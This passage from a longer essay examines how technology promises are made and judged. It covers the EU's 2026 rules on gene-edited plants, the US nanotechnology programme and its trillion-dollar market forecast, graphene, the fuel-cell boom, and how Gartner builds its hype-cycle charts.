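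The bigger difficulty is that these studies compare modified seed with ordinary seed. They can show that the crops were worth buying, which rebuts the claim that farmers were simply fooled. But Vanloqueren and Baret's argument is about how genetic engineering compares with what agroecology might have achieved with similar support, and field trials cannot test a farming method that nobody had the money to develop.

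### Europe rewrites its rules

The dual description has returned with gene editing, which changes DNA at chosen places and need not add anything from another species. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, report that Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel prize for the best-known editing tool, CRISPR, compared it to a surgeon's scalpel and earlier genetic modification to a blacksmith's hammer. Yet promoters had once called that earlier technique cleaner and more precise than plant breeding.

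In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that the EU's 2001 law on genetically modified organisms also covered plants made by new methods of mutation. Supporters of gene editing spent the next eight years trying to change the law. They succeeded on 17 June 2026, when the European Parliament adopted new rules by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026).

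The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers two such techniques. One makes targeted changes to a plant's own DNA, and the other inserts genetic material from plants that breeders could have crossed with it. The preamble divides the resulting plants into two categories. Category 1 contains plants that could also occur naturally or come from conventional breeding. The legislators call these plants "equivalent" to conventional ones, say their risks are comparable, and exempt them from the law on genetically modified organisms. Plants with more complex changes fall into category 2 and still need a risk assessment and authorisation.

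The same preamble promises that edited plants could resist disease, cope with climate change, use less water and yield more, and states that the techniques are fairly quick and easy to apply. EUbusiness described the techniques as making "faster, more targeted and more precise changes" than conventional breeding. The plants are thus exempt on the grounds that conventional breeding could have produced them, even though their value lies in how hard breeders would find it to produce them that way.

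Much of this contradiction disappears if the invention lies in knowing which change to make. Any of thousands of small mutations might arise by chance in a potato field, but finding the one that protects the plant from blight may take years. A laboratory can then make that change on purpose. This defence is weaker for a plant that combines many edits, since the chance of all of them arising together by ordinary means soon becomes negligible.

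Under the regulation, a plant counts as equivalent to a conventional one only if its genetic changes stay within limits on size and number. Opponents reject that test. According to *Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen*, a report in the German newspaper taz, the lawyer Gerd Winter argues that counting changes is misleading because even a small one can greatly alter how a plant functions. He is right that small changes can have large effects. In humans, a change to a single letter of DNA causes sickle-cell disease. But small mutations also arise in conventional breeding, and European law doesn't require a special safety assessment for each of those. The limits are therefore a stronger reason to think that the old law treated similar plants differently than to think that every plant in category 1 is safe. The legislators also had a practical argument, because no laboratory test can tell an edited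 plant from a conventional one with exactly the same DNA.

The legislators also learned from the first generation of crops to consider what farmers would do with a plant, which comparing the harvested beans would not have shown. Plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, however small the change. According to the preamble, growing weedkiller-tolerant plants badly can lead to resistant weeds or heavier spraying "regardless of the breeding technique".

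Patents remain available for plants that safety law treats as ordinary. Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that a plant's category affects its route to market but not whether it can be patented. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* adds that patents will not cover traits or sequences that occur in nature or that breeders produce by biological means. If a change could occur in nature but hasn't yet, the safety regulator may therefore treat the plant as ordinary while the patent office treats the change as new. Companies that want category 1 status must declare the relevant patents, and the Commission has promised to study how patents affect breeding and access to seed. Parliament rejected amendments that would have restricted patents immediately.

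The European Commission says the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but that most of it applies only from 17 July 2028 and edited plants remain under the old rules until then. The Commission still has to adopt detailed rules for checking whether a plant belongs in category 1, and it plans to hold a conference on 3 December 2026 about putting the law into practice.

Slovakia has challenged the regulation at the Court of Justice in case C-1034/26, as GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports. The Slovak government cites public protests and effects it considers too little understood, according to BIO AUSTRIA (2026), an association of organic farmers that wants Austria to support the case. In September, eight companies that avoid genetic modification and four farming associations asked the EU's General Court to annul the regulation. Winter,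 who wrote their complaint, told taz that the judges must first decide whether it is admissible.

From 2028, seed bags will carry a category 1 label, but food made from the plants will not. Joly observes that "consumers' right to choose" became a powerful slogan in Europe after the mad cow crisis. BIO AUSTRIA now appeals to the same idea. Without a label on food, it will be harder to learn whether shoppers want what the promoters promised. Farmers will still be able to choose, because the seed is labelled. The regulation also requires officials to monitor how the plants affect sustainability, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). That monitoring will be most useful if the Commission decides before the first harvest how much less water or pesticide would count as success.

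## Nanotechnology and the trillion-dollar forecast

Nanotechnology is the study and control of matter at sizes of about 1 to 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. At this scale, some materials become stronger, change colour or react more readily. Computer chips, sunscreens and medicines can contain parts this small. Nanotechnology is therefore an umbrella term, like membrane technology, but it covers a far larger field. The US government has coordinated its nanotechnology research through the National Nanotechnology Initiative since fiscal year 2001. Advocates first promised a new industrial revolution, and soon after a trillion-dollar market.

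### Drexler's machines and Roco's programme

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, made the field's first famous promise. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described "assemblers", imaginary machines no bigger than a protein that could build almost any object. *Will Small be Beautiful?* (McCray, 2005) traces how such ideas reached Congress. In June 1992 Drexler told a hearing called by Senator Al Gore that controlling single molecules could make manufacturing cleaner and more efficient than anything then known. Gore was enthusiastic, but many scientists were hostile, and one critic called the subject "nanoreligion". Nobody had built an assembler, and some critics thought that one would violate basic laws of physics.

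Scientists who wanted research money had reason to keep away from Drexler, although they benefited from the interest he had created. Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, wanted a serious programme without the exaggerated claims. He helped organise a sober survey of foreign research in 1997. On 11 March 1999 he spent two hours at the White House presenting a plan that would cost about $500 million in its first year.

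McCray found that Drexler's images returned once the campaign for funding intensified. Neal Lane, a physicist who served as President Clinton's science adviser, spoke to Congress about manufactured objects that could repair themselves. When Clinton announced the programme in January 2000, he imagined storing the contents of the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube.

Three months later Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine that self-copying assemblers might escape control and destroy whole ecosystems. He wanted a moratorium on further research. McCray found no direct evidence that the article influenced Congress that summer, but it made it awkward for the programme to be associated with assemblers. Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist who had testified in favour of the initiative, later argued publicly that assemblers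 were chemically impossible. The law that Congress passed in 2003 ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves, a process chemists were already working on.

The social scientist Cynthia Selin described this change in 2007 as a dispute about time. Drexler had used the word "nanotechnology" to describe a distant future, and scientists and officials shifted its meaning towards materials they could make soon. They kept much of the excitement he had created but excluded the imagined machines that had caused it.

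Drexler probably sped up official interest more than he created it. Two IBM researchers won a Nobel prize in 1986 for a microscope that could show single atoms, and in 1990 two others reported spelling out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. Japan pledged about 225 million dollars for nanotechnology in 1991. Given the microscope, the images and the competition from Japan, American scientists might have won a programme without him, though perhaps a later or smaller one.

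### A country that was not falling behind

Foreign competition was one of the advocates' strongest arguments. In November 1999 Clinton's outside science advisers warned that the United States lacked an early lead in nanotechnology and could not risk coming second. Spending figures in *International Strategy for Nanotechnology Research and Development* (Roco, 2001) make the lack of a lead hard to believe. In fiscal 1997 the American government spent 116 million dollars on the field, against 120 million in Japan and 126 million in western Europe. By 1999 it was spending 255 million, while Japan spent 157 million and western Europe 179 million.

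The American government already had the largest budget of the three when its advisers feared coming second, though spending is a poor measure of scientific results and Japan may have used its money better. Roco later noted that the American programme had stimulated activity in other countries, where people were also worried about "not losing the train this time". Each government could then cite the others' spending as a reason to raise its own.

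Politicians also supported the initiative for reasons that had little to do with the science. Smalley told Congress that nanotechnology was "small science", so the money would go to individual researchers across the country instead of a few giant laboratories. Senator Trent Lott hoped that some of the new facilities would go to states like his own Mississippi, which received little federal research money. The broad promise was useful because its supporters did not have to agree on what they wanted from it.

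### The money since 2001

American government spending on nanotechnology rose from 270 million dollars in fiscal 2000 to 422 million in 2001. The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which President George W. Bush signed in December 2003, gave the programme a legal basis and authorised about 3.7 billion dollars over four years. It also required annual reports and regular outside reviews. By 2005, according to the National Academies, 11 agencies were reporting combined spending of about 1.1 billion dollars a year.

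The budget stayed above a billion dollars under presidents of both parties. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget* describes that year's request of 2.2 billion dollars as a record. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026), the president's next request was 1.45 billion dollars, just over a third less than agencies spent in 2024. The NSF's share would fall from 453 million dollars to 131 million. Including the 2026 request, which Congress does not have to follow, the total since 2001 comes to nearly 47 billion dollars.

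The case for the spending has also changed. The council now presents nanotechnology as a foundation for artificial intelligence, quantum information science and other current priorities. This description is partly accurate, since advanced chips have nanoscale parts, but it also lets supporters justify spending under an old umbrella term by its usefulness to work under newer ones.

### New research or new labels?

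Officials calculate the 47 billion dollars by adding up what each agency reports spending on research it counts as nanotechnology. The total can rise because scientists are doing more of this research or because agencies are counting more of their existing research as nanotechnology.

NASA, for example, changed what it counts in the 2026 supplement. According to a footnote, its figures now include work by its science directorate that it did not report in earlier years. NASA reported 80 million dollars for 2024, but the footnote does not give the amount that came from the wider count.

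A much larger sum seems to come from the pandemic. JD Supra, a legal news site, put the total since 2001 at almost 29 billion dollars, including the request for 2020. Five years later the total was over 45 billion. Five budgets of about 2.2 billion each would account for at most 11 billion of the 16 billion increase. The remaining 5 billion closely matches the 4.95 billion dollars of supplementary money that the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, an agency for medical emergencies, reported for 2020 to 2022. Some covid vaccines carry their genetic instructions in tiny particles of fat, so there is a technical case for counting the money as nanotechnology funding. But governments wanted a vaccine, and would have paid for one whether or not it used nanotechnology.

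Relabelling began with the programme itself. Twelve agencies were already paying for nanoscale research in the 1990s, so most of the 422 million dollars in the first year continued earlier spending. The official definition made it easy to include old work, such as a chemist's twenty years of research on 50-nanometre particles. Borup and Konrad observed in 2004 that the nanotechnology label had come to cover existing work in materials physics, chemistry and biochemistry. They also reported tension within the field, because some scientists found the label limiting as well as useful.

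These figures show how agencies labelled their budgets, but not how many scientists rewrote their grant applications without changing their plans. To find out, someone could compare the experiments that the same researchers proposed before and after 2000, ignoring the titles. Some of the money did pay for new things. The NSF set up six nanoscale research centres in 2001, and construction of a 55-million-dollar institute began in Santa Barbara in 2003. In a 2025 outside review, the National Academies considered the shared instruments and laboratories so important that they recommended renaming the programme the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure".

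### Where the trillion dollars came from

The trillion-dollar forecast came from an NSF workshop in 2000. Roco reported that nanotechnology would affect about a trillion dollars' worth of products within 10 to 15 years, and said that the estimate used information from industry. He then divided the trillion by an assumed output of 500,000 dollars per worker to forecast two million nanotechnology jobs. The jobs forecast therefore added no independent support for the trillion-dollar estimate.

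Roco also divided the two million jobs among the world's regions, based on the sales of one company that made microscopes for seeing atoms. The company made 40 to 45 per cent of its sales in the United States, so he estimated that the country would need 800,000 to 900,000 of the workers. The sales were a reasonable indication of where laboratories were buying equipment in 2001, but weak evidence of where factories would be hiring in 2015.

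The forecast did not launch the programme. Clinton announced the initiative in January 2000, and the estimate appeared in print in March 2001, according to Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype*. The forecast could still have helped the budget grow and the 2003 Act pass, but showing that would require evidence that particular legislators relied on it.

The forecast's wording changed as others repeated it. Roco had written about products that nanotechnology would affect, but the trade magazine Electronic Design reported that the NSF foresaw "a trillion-dollar market for nanotechnology". In a white paper quoted by Nanowerk, the consultancy Cientifica complained that funding applications and government policy documents kept citing the NSF's numbers. The white paper itself misstated the jobs forecast as 200 million, a hundred times the original figure.

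Other consultancies soon produced larger figures. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), an official review of the initiative, discussed a forecast by Lux Research that nanotechnology would bring in 2.6 trillion dollars by 2014, or 15 per cent of the world's manufacturing output. The reviewers wrote that they "could not verify the basis" for it. They also reported Lux's estimate that about 1,200 nanotechnology start-ups had created only about 6,250 jobs worldwide by 2004.

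### What the forecasters counted

Most of the difference between high and low forecasts comes from what they include. Cientifica counted the full price of any product with a nanotechnology component. If a dose of a drug cost 100 dollars and contained 10 cents' worth of nanomaterial, Cientifica counted 100 dollars. Nanowerk explains that Lux's method would count the value of every Chevrolet Impala because one part contained nanoparticles. Nanowerk (2010) reported a narrower forecast that counted only the materials, tools and devices themselves.

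| Forecast | For | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roco, from the NSF workshop | about 2015 | products that nanotechnology affects | $1 trillion |
| Lux Research, in the National Research Council review | 2014 | revenue from products using nanotechnology | $2.6 trillion |
| Cientifica, in Nanowerk | 2015 | whole products, including computer chips | $2.95 trillion |
| Cientifica, in Nanowerk | 2015 | whole products, without computer chips | $1.5 trillion |
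| Market report in Nanowerk | 2015 | nanomaterials, tools and devices | $26 billion |

Computer chips make up almost half of Cientifica's larger figure. Their circuits had shrunk below 100 nanometres, so a large existing industry now counted as nanotechnology. Lux estimated nanotechnology sales of 158 billion dollars in 2004, but 92 per cent came from established products such as chips, metal alloys and zeolites (porous minerals that industry had used for decades).

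On the broadest count, the original forecast came true early. According to PCI Magazine's *Market Report on Emerging Nanotechnology Now Available*, Lux found that products using nanotechnology brought in more than a trillion dollars in 2013. Yet *The long view of nanotechnology development* (Roco, 2011) put the market at about a quarter of a trillion in 2009. If both figures measure the same thing, sales grew by about 41 per cent a year for four years. More likely, at least part of the rise came from a different way of counting.

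The value of a nanomaterial to buyers is the extra amount they would pay for a product because it contains the material. Suppose a car costs 20,000 dollars and its bumper contains 5 dollars' worth of nanoparticles that make it lighter, for which buyers will pay 30 dollars more. A broad market forecast would include the full 20,000 dollars and a narrow one only the 5, but the improvement is worth 30 dollars, less any extra cost of making it. A fair assessment of the public programme would also have to estimate how many such bumpers would exist without it.

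Nobody has those figures for the whole economy. The National Research Council said in 2006 that it lacked the data for a rigorous analysis. Bergeson & Campbell's *NNI Posts Report on Symposium on Assessing the Economic Impact of Nanotechnology* reports that a 2012 symposium on measuring those effects concluded that more pilot studies were needed. The forecast's success is therefore weak evidence of what the programme achieved, since a trillion dollars' worth of products was likely to contain something smaller than 100 nanometres by 2015 in any case.

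### When delay becomes a wrong

In December 2004 the US Under Secretary of Commerce for Technology told a conference that trying to halt progress in nanotechnology would be "unethical" because the technology might feed the hungry, clean up pollution, give sight to the blind and lengthen life. Joly quotes the speech at length.

His argument treats possible benefits as already owed to people. Anyone who asks for a delay then seems to be taking those benefits from the hungry and the blind, and has to defend herself. The person making the promise no longer has to show that it is likely to come true. Joly suspects that such moral appeals are replacing the older appeal to progress.

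Delay can do harm, and the argument is strong when the benefit is specific. If a treatment has a 5 per cent chance of working and would save 10,000 lives a year if it did, a year's delay would lead to 500 more deaths on average. A regulator should weigh that against the harm a year of testing might prevent. But the speech included no probability or date for any of its cures, so nobody could do this calculation.

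It also treated nanotechnology as a single thing that people could only continue or halt. The campaign group ETC had asked in 2003 for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials until governments had assessed their effects. Testing silver-coated socks for two years before selling them, for example, would not delay a cure for blindness. The moratorium would have delayed some useful products, but it was much narrower than halting scientific progress.

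### Ethics research from the start

Nanotechnology's supporters wanted to avoid a repeat of the dispute over genetically modified crops. At a Senate hearing on the initiative in May 2000, Senator Christopher Bond mentioned the "hysteria and fear" around genetically modified food. The initiative paid for research on social and ethical questions from its first years, and the 2003 Act required agencies to consider such concerns and seek the public's views. Roco (2003) estimated in *Broader societal issues of nanotechnology* that about $30 million a year went to research with educational and societal implications. Most social scientists who studied nanotechnology began only after this money became available.

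The funders wanted to find problems early and to avoid a public backlash. These aims could conflict, because a backlash was easier to avoid if researchers found few problems. Joly cites work by Arie Rip on promoters' "fears of the public fears". People who expect the public to be irrational may pay for studies of its attitudes when they should be asking whether its objections are right.

Research on physical risks had some effect on policy. Animal studies had found that some carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon, damage the lungs. In 2013 the US workplace health institute, NIOSH, recommended a limit on the amount of nanotubes in the air that workers breathe, but employers did not have to follow it. In 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency began requiring companies to report information about certain nanoscale chemicals. The European Union went further and has required cosmetics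 companies to label nanomaterials since 2013.

It is much harder to name a binding rule that came out of the ethics research. In 2008, NSF-funded researchers brought together 74 citizens at six sites to discuss using technology to enhance human abilities. No agency had to act on their recommendations. Joly also argues that debates about human enhancement and runaway machines drew attention away from what laboratories were doing. Workers who handled nanotube powder, for example, had a more immediate need for good masks.

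Nanotechnology never faced protests on the scale of those against genetically modified crops. The products may explain this better than the early ethics work, which supporters could credit. Stain-resistant trousers and sunscreens did not threaten farmers' independence, and shoppers could easily avoid them. Telling how much the ethics funding mattered would require a comparison with a country that sold the same products without funding such research.

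The proposed budget for 2026 would cut spending on what the government calls responsible development, which includes safety research, more sharply than the rest of the programme. This spending was 53.9 million dollars in 2024, or 2.4 per cent of the total. The request for 2026 was 15.5 million, or 1.1 per cent. NIOSH, which had recommended the nanotube limit, would get nothing.

### Why firms waited for one another

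Despite the enthusiasm for nanotechnology, firms did not rush to make products with it. Parandian, Rip and te Kulve examined this problem in *Dual dynamics of promises, and waiting games around emerging nanotechnologies* (2012). A broad promise attracts many firms because they can join the field with little investment and without choosing a product. A specific promise requires a firm to build something, test it and find customers. Each firm may prefer to let another take that risk first, and if they all wait, the result is what the paper calls a waiting game.

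Suppose two companies could make a nanoparticle film that keeps food fresh. A production line would cost each of them 10 million euros and bring in 14 million. The first to enter must also spend 6 million on safety tests and on convincing regulators, and the second can rely on the results. The first company loses 2 million, while the second makes 4 million. Both will wait, even though each would make 1 million if they split the 6 million evenly.

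To end the waiting, the two companies need a binding agreement to share the cost of the tests, or a government that pays for them. If the government spent 6 million on the tests, the companies would make 8 million between them. One company would also go first if it could get a patent or a loyal customer worth more than the 2 million it would otherwise lose. A shared timetable like the chip makers' would not work, because each film maker would rather go second.

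The broad promise can make waiting seem safer. A manager who believes nanotechnology is coming anyway has little reason to fear that the market will never open without his company. He can send people to conferences and buy a few samples while he waits.

Makers of carbon nanotubes built factories early, but demand fell short. The National Research Council cited an estimate that the factories were running at no more than half of capacity. Customers may have been waiting for someone else to prove that nanotubes were safe and useful, or nanotubes may have been too expensive for what they did. In the first case, orders should have risen soon after one customer published good test results, whereas in the second they would have depended on cheaper production.

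Since 2004, American agencies have tried to take on part of the early risk by giving small companies just over $2.7 billion for nanotechnology development through two grant programmes. The grants help a company build a first product, but they don't guarantee that a larger manufacturer will buy it.

### Graphene and the contents of the jar

Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, later went through a similar rise within nanotechnology. It is extremely strong for its weight and a very good conductor. Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated it at the University of Manchester in 2004 and won the Nobel prize in 2010. Promoters talked of bendable phones and chips faster than silicon ones. In 2013 the European Union started the Graphene Flagship, a research programme with a planned budget of a billion euros over ten years.

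The promised faster chips soon proved hard to make because ordinary graphene keeps conducting when a transistor should be off. Researchers could modify the graphene so that it switched off, but this tended to spoil the properties that had made it attractive.

Buyers also had trouble getting graphene. Kauling and colleagues tested powders from 60 suppliers for *The Worldwide Graphene Flake Production* (2018). Most contained less than 10 per cent graphene, and none contained more than 50 per cent. Much of the rest was fine graphite, the material in pencils. Relabelling had spread from grant applications to products. A manufacturer whose trial failed could not tell whether graphene was useless for the job or the powder contained hardly any.

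The narrower promise had the advantage of being testable. "Nanotechnology" covers so much that no laboratory test could show that a supplier's claim was empty, but anyone with the right equipment can count the layers in a flake of carbon. In 2021 the International Organization for Standardization published a method for doing this with powders. A common test also gives buyers less reason to wait, because they no longer each have to work out how to check what they have bought.

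By then some manufacturers had found modest uses for graphene. Ford announced in 2018 that it would add the material to foam parts under the bonnet to reduce noise and help the parts withstand heat. The foam contained less than half a per cent graphene, but a market forecast that counts whole products could include the price of the entire car.

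## Fuel cells and the Gartner hype cycle

Graphene's promoters talked of chips faster than silicon ones, and a few years later Ford was mixing tiny amounts of graphene into foam. Many managers would place that story on the hype cycle, a curve introduced in 1995 by Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the American advisory company Gartner. It shows enthusiasm for a new technology rising sharply, collapsing and then partly recovering. The curve is probably the best-known account of what happens after people stop believing a promise. Fuel cells are a good test of it because researchers tracked newspapers, conferences and company projects through both the boom and the disappointment.

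### The curve and its phases

*Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) explained the curve to Gartner's clients. It starts with a technology trigger, such as a breakthrough, a public demonstration or just a press release. Laboratories have prototypes, but nothing is on sale. Newspapers then begin to speculate about the technology, venture capitalists invest, and the first products appear, which are expensive and hard to use. In 2002 a Bluetooth headset cost $200, although Linden and Fenn expected the chip inside it to eventually cost about $5.

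At the peak of inflated expectations, many small suppliers enter the market and some early investors think about selling. Most companies are still only looking at the technology. Then the first customers run into problems, the press turns hostile, and the technology enters the trough of disillusionment, where suppliers merge or fail. Fewer than 5 per cent of potential customers have adopted it by this point. On the slope of enlightenment, the surviving suppliers improve their products and more cautious companies start trials. The plateau of productivity begins when about 30 per cent of the intended customers have adopted or are adopting the technology.

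Linden and Fenn thought that a normal technology takes five to eight years to go through the whole cycle, a fast one two to four, and a slow one a decade or two. Pollock and Williams (2026) say in *After Hype* that Fenn took the names of the phases partly from *The Pilgrim's Progress*, John Bunyan's religious story of 1678, whose hero sinks into a bog of despair early in his journey and eventually reaches heaven. The curve also ends in success, although many technologies never succeed.

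### What the vertical axis measures

In 2003 the vertical axis of the hype cycle was labelled "visibility", but the version Pollock and Williams reproduce in their book plots "expectations". These are different, since a nuclear accident, for example, makes reactors far more visible while lowering what people expect of them.

Another problem is that the two halves of the curve have different causes. Linden and Fenn wrote that media speculation drives the first rise, while better performance and growing sales drive the second. Gartner's analysts place a young technology on the curve mainly by how much hype surrounds it, and give more weight to its maturity later on. The curve therefore mostly tracks excitement at first and progress later. Someone who counts newspaper articles may find the rise and the fall but no recovery, even for a technology that succeeds, because journalists seldom write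 about technologies that work as expected.

Linden and Fenn also listed exceptions. Text messaging spread without much of a peak or a trough. "Phoenix" technologies, among which they counted artificial intelligence, go through the cycle repeatedly. "Ghost" technologies work but attract too few customers, and may disappear or come back. In 2003 their ghosts included video on demand, four years before Netflix began streaming films. Other technologies die out or become part of different products. These exceptions are sensible, but since technologies can also take anywhere from two to twenty years to move through the cycle, very few histories could contradict the curve.

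### A power station in the cellar

A fuel cell makes electricity from hydrogen and oxygen without burning them. The reaction also gives off heat, so a unit the size of a boiler could warm a house and supply some of its electricity. It would extract the hydrogen from natural gas. Researchers call fuel cells for buildings and power plants "stationary", to distinguish them from those in cars.

Ruef and Markard (2005) counted articles about fuel cells in leading German-language newspapers from 1994 to 2004. There were few until 1997, when the number began to climb steeply, reaching a peak in 2001 before collapsing. In a longer 2010 article, they reported that the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung ran 120 articles on fuel cells in 2001, compared with 170 on the death of Princess Diana in 1997.

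A falling number of articles may only mean that editors had lost interest, so Ruef and Markard also read what the articles predicted. Up to 1998, journalists were enthusiastic but vague. From 1999 to 2001, they expected fuel cells on the market very soon, above all as heating units for ordinary houses, the "power station in the cellar". Several manufacturers had forecast a launch in 2001 and missed it, but newspapers kept reporting that success was close. The tone changed only in 2002, when articles began to put the launch no earlier than 2010, though they still described the technology's future as bright.

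In March 2003 the head of the boiler maker Vaillant said that a fuel cell heater would have to cost about 1,000 euros per kilowatt to compete, and that he didn't know when it would. Two months later the Frankfurter Allgemeine put the manufacturing cost at 20,000 to 50,000 euros per kilowatt of electrical output. If the two figures are comparable, the heaters were 20 to 50 times too expensive. They also lasted only about two years, so a household would have needed ten of them over the lifetime of one conventional heater. The gap was almost certainly no smaller in 2001, when the newspapers expected sales to begin.

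### After the peak

Companies and ministries mostly did not pull out when enthusiasm fell after 2001, which suggests that enthusiasm was not all that kept the work going. The number of fuel cell conference days peaked a year after the newspaper coverage and then fell only moderately. Organisers may plan conferences up to two years ahead, which explains the delay but not why so many conferences continued. Before about 2000, only Vaillant and the Swiss company Sulzer Hexis had been developing fuel cell heaters, but several other European boiler makers then joined them. From 2002 German states started many programmes, and by 2005 almost every state had one.

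The trade magazine Modern Power Systems reported that revenue also grew at North American fuel cell companies, rising 71 per cent in 2002 to $219 million, though they made large operating losses.

Individual projects did less well than the field. *Hopes, Hypes & Disappointments* (Konrad and Ruef, 2007) traced what each company active in Germany had built. Vaillant had installed more than 30 demonstration plants and then 56 units of a later model for field tests. A group that included Bosch's heating business had broken up, and there was no news of the joint venture between Alstom and Ballard after six demonstration plants. Sulzer Hexis had put more than 100 heaters into buildings before its owner closed it in 2005. In 2007 its successor, Hexis, was testing four units of a new model.

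Konrad and Ruef explained the contrast by separating three levels of expectation. Specific expectations concern a single product or project, for example that Sulzer Hexis will sell a heater next year. Generalised expectations concern a type of technology or a use for it, for example that fuel cells will heat many homes within five years. Frames are broad ideas of what society needs, such as a protected climate, a secure energy supply or a hydrogen economy, and they give people a reason to care about fuel cells. After 2001 people postponed their generalised expectations by years but kept the frames, so an official whose state had paid for late and costly heaters could still defend the programme as climate policy.

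The boom had also created associations, committees, research networks and funding schemes, which continued after the newspapers lost interest. *Technological hype and disappointment* (2012), a wider study of hydrogen and fuel cells, concludes that the disappointment mostly hurt places where high hopes had not yet led to stable institutions and long-term commitments.

This is good evidence that work can continue after public enthusiasm falls, but weaker evidence about why it does. In 2010 Ruef and Markard acknowledged that they had not directly examined how expectations affected what companies did. Some of the work may also have continued only because it was already funded. A four-year grant awarded in 2002 would support a laboratory until 2006, even if the ministry had lost all faith in it by 2003. To distinguish continued support from existing commitments, a researcher would need to look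 at which grants came up for renewal after 2002 and how many the ministries renewed.

Konrad, Markard and colleagues (2012) report in *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment* that organisations also reacted differently. A boiler maker with a test programme and a patent has more reason to stay in fuel cells through a bad year than a bank that holds a few shares.

### Why the curves differ

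In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) studied three other cases: internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at temperatures less cold than older superconductors need. They found that the patterns of hype varied a great deal between cases, and that how well a field coped with disappointment depended on how expectations at different levels affected one another.

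If an internet call sounds terrible, the company can fix the software within weeks and customers can hear the difference, so a bad product need not damage hopes for the whole technology. In a field with only a few slow, expensive trials, one failure may change what people believe about the rest of the field.

*On the relation between communication and innovation activities* (2015) compares hybrid cars with fuel cell cars and finds that companies have a strong incentive to raise expectations when their product depends on new infrastructure. A hybrid can fill up at any petrol station, so its maker can sell it without waiting for anyone else. A hydrogen car is useless without hydrogen stations, and nobody will build those unless they expect the cars. The car maker therefore has to convince others that hydrogen cars are coming, much as chip companies needed their suppliers to believe in a common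 date. If this is right, the height of a hype peak partly reflects how many others have to act first, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a measure of either quality or dishonesty.

The same technology can also have different curves in different countries. In the Finnish university thesis *Hypesyklin tunnistaminen tietyistä jätteenkäsittelyteknologioista*, Rantanen looked for the hype cycle in press coverage of waste treatment. Coverage of two technologies strongly resembled the cycle in the United States, and coverage of two others did in Germany. This would be unexpected if the curve were a property of the technology itself.

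Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) reviewed the hype cycle model and searched Gartner's own records for examples. They found inconsistencies, and suggested that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries without assuming that all three occur in Gartner's order. The investor Michael Mullany went through Gartner's charts from 2000 onwards and concluded that few technologies had gone through a recognisable hype cycle. He also found that the charts had missed most of the period's important technologies in their early years.

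So the full pattern seems to be uncommon, at least on Gartner's charts. A reliable percentage would require a list of technologies made before anyone knew how they would turn out, and a single measure followed throughout. Gartner's charts provide neither, because of how analysts make them.

### How a dot gets its place

Gartner publishes more than a hundred hype cycles a year, each covering a different field. A typical chart plots a couple of dozen technologies along the curve. Gartner's clients are mostly organisations that buy technology, which pay for subscriptions that include personal advice. Suppliers and investors study the charts too. Gartner needs its clients to renew, so it has a commercial reason to cover the technologies they are already asking about.

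Pollock and Williams, of the University of Edinburgh, spent years studying the analysts who do this work. Each dot has its own analyst, who draws on financial forecasts, supplier briefings, conversations with clients and press coverage, and may also check Google Trends. The analyst then has to defend the dot's position to colleagues. One analyst said that a chart was the result of 50 or 60 people arguing, and that some charts involved 400 people. Another admitted that the final position is a judgement call.

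Analysts told Pollock and Williams that people tend to think their own subject is further along than it is, and that inexperienced colleagues want to move their dots forward every year without much evidence. Arguing with a sceptical colleague who covers a different technology is a useful check on this.

Some of Gartner's practices make the charts less useful as evidence, however. "We never go backwards," one analyst said. If he had placed a technology too far along, he would leave it there until the market caught up. Pollock and Williams found exceptions, including two artificial intelligence technologies that moved back in 2024. But when analysts mostly move dots in one direction, technologies will seem to advance even when they don't. Another analyst described a rule that removes a technology after three years to make room for new ones. A chart with that rule can't show a technology completing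 the cycle, which normally takes five to eight years, or stalling in its fourth year.

The analysts know that the charts have consequences. One said that suppliers sometimes change what they do to fit the hype cycle. Another had worked with big American banks that used it to help decide how to spend their innovation budgets. When Gartner dropped "big data" from a chart, people in that business were alarmed, and commentators wondered whether the technology had disappointed. One analyst recalled clients who had bought a technology early because its dot was moving quickly, and then couldn't use it.

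Suppliers have learned to manage the process. *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a chapter of the book, describes specialists in "analyst relations" who prepare young companies to meet Gartner by coaching them on which category to claim, what evidence to bring and which boasts to leave out. The coaching can make the companies' claims more accurate, since an analyst will ask for proof that a journalist might not, but it can also help a weak company sound strong.

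It is harder to say whether the charts are self-fulfilling. If Gartner places a technology at the peak and cautious clients hold back, suppliers lose orders, some go bankrupt, and the trough arrives as forecast. But Gartner also tells clients that the trough can be a good time to start looking, and if enough of them follow that advice, their orders will make the trough shallower than forecast. The interviews establish that people act on the charts, but they can't show which effect is larger.

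### A field called hype studies

Pollock and Williams want researchers to set up a new field, hype studies. They say its members should not assume that hype is false or that it is useful, and should follow a claim for years rather than study only the early excitement. They distinguish "wild" hype, the bold and largely unchecked claims of entrepreneurs, from "tamed" hype, which analysts question, classify and compare. They think the taming began after the dotcom crash and that much hype is still wild.

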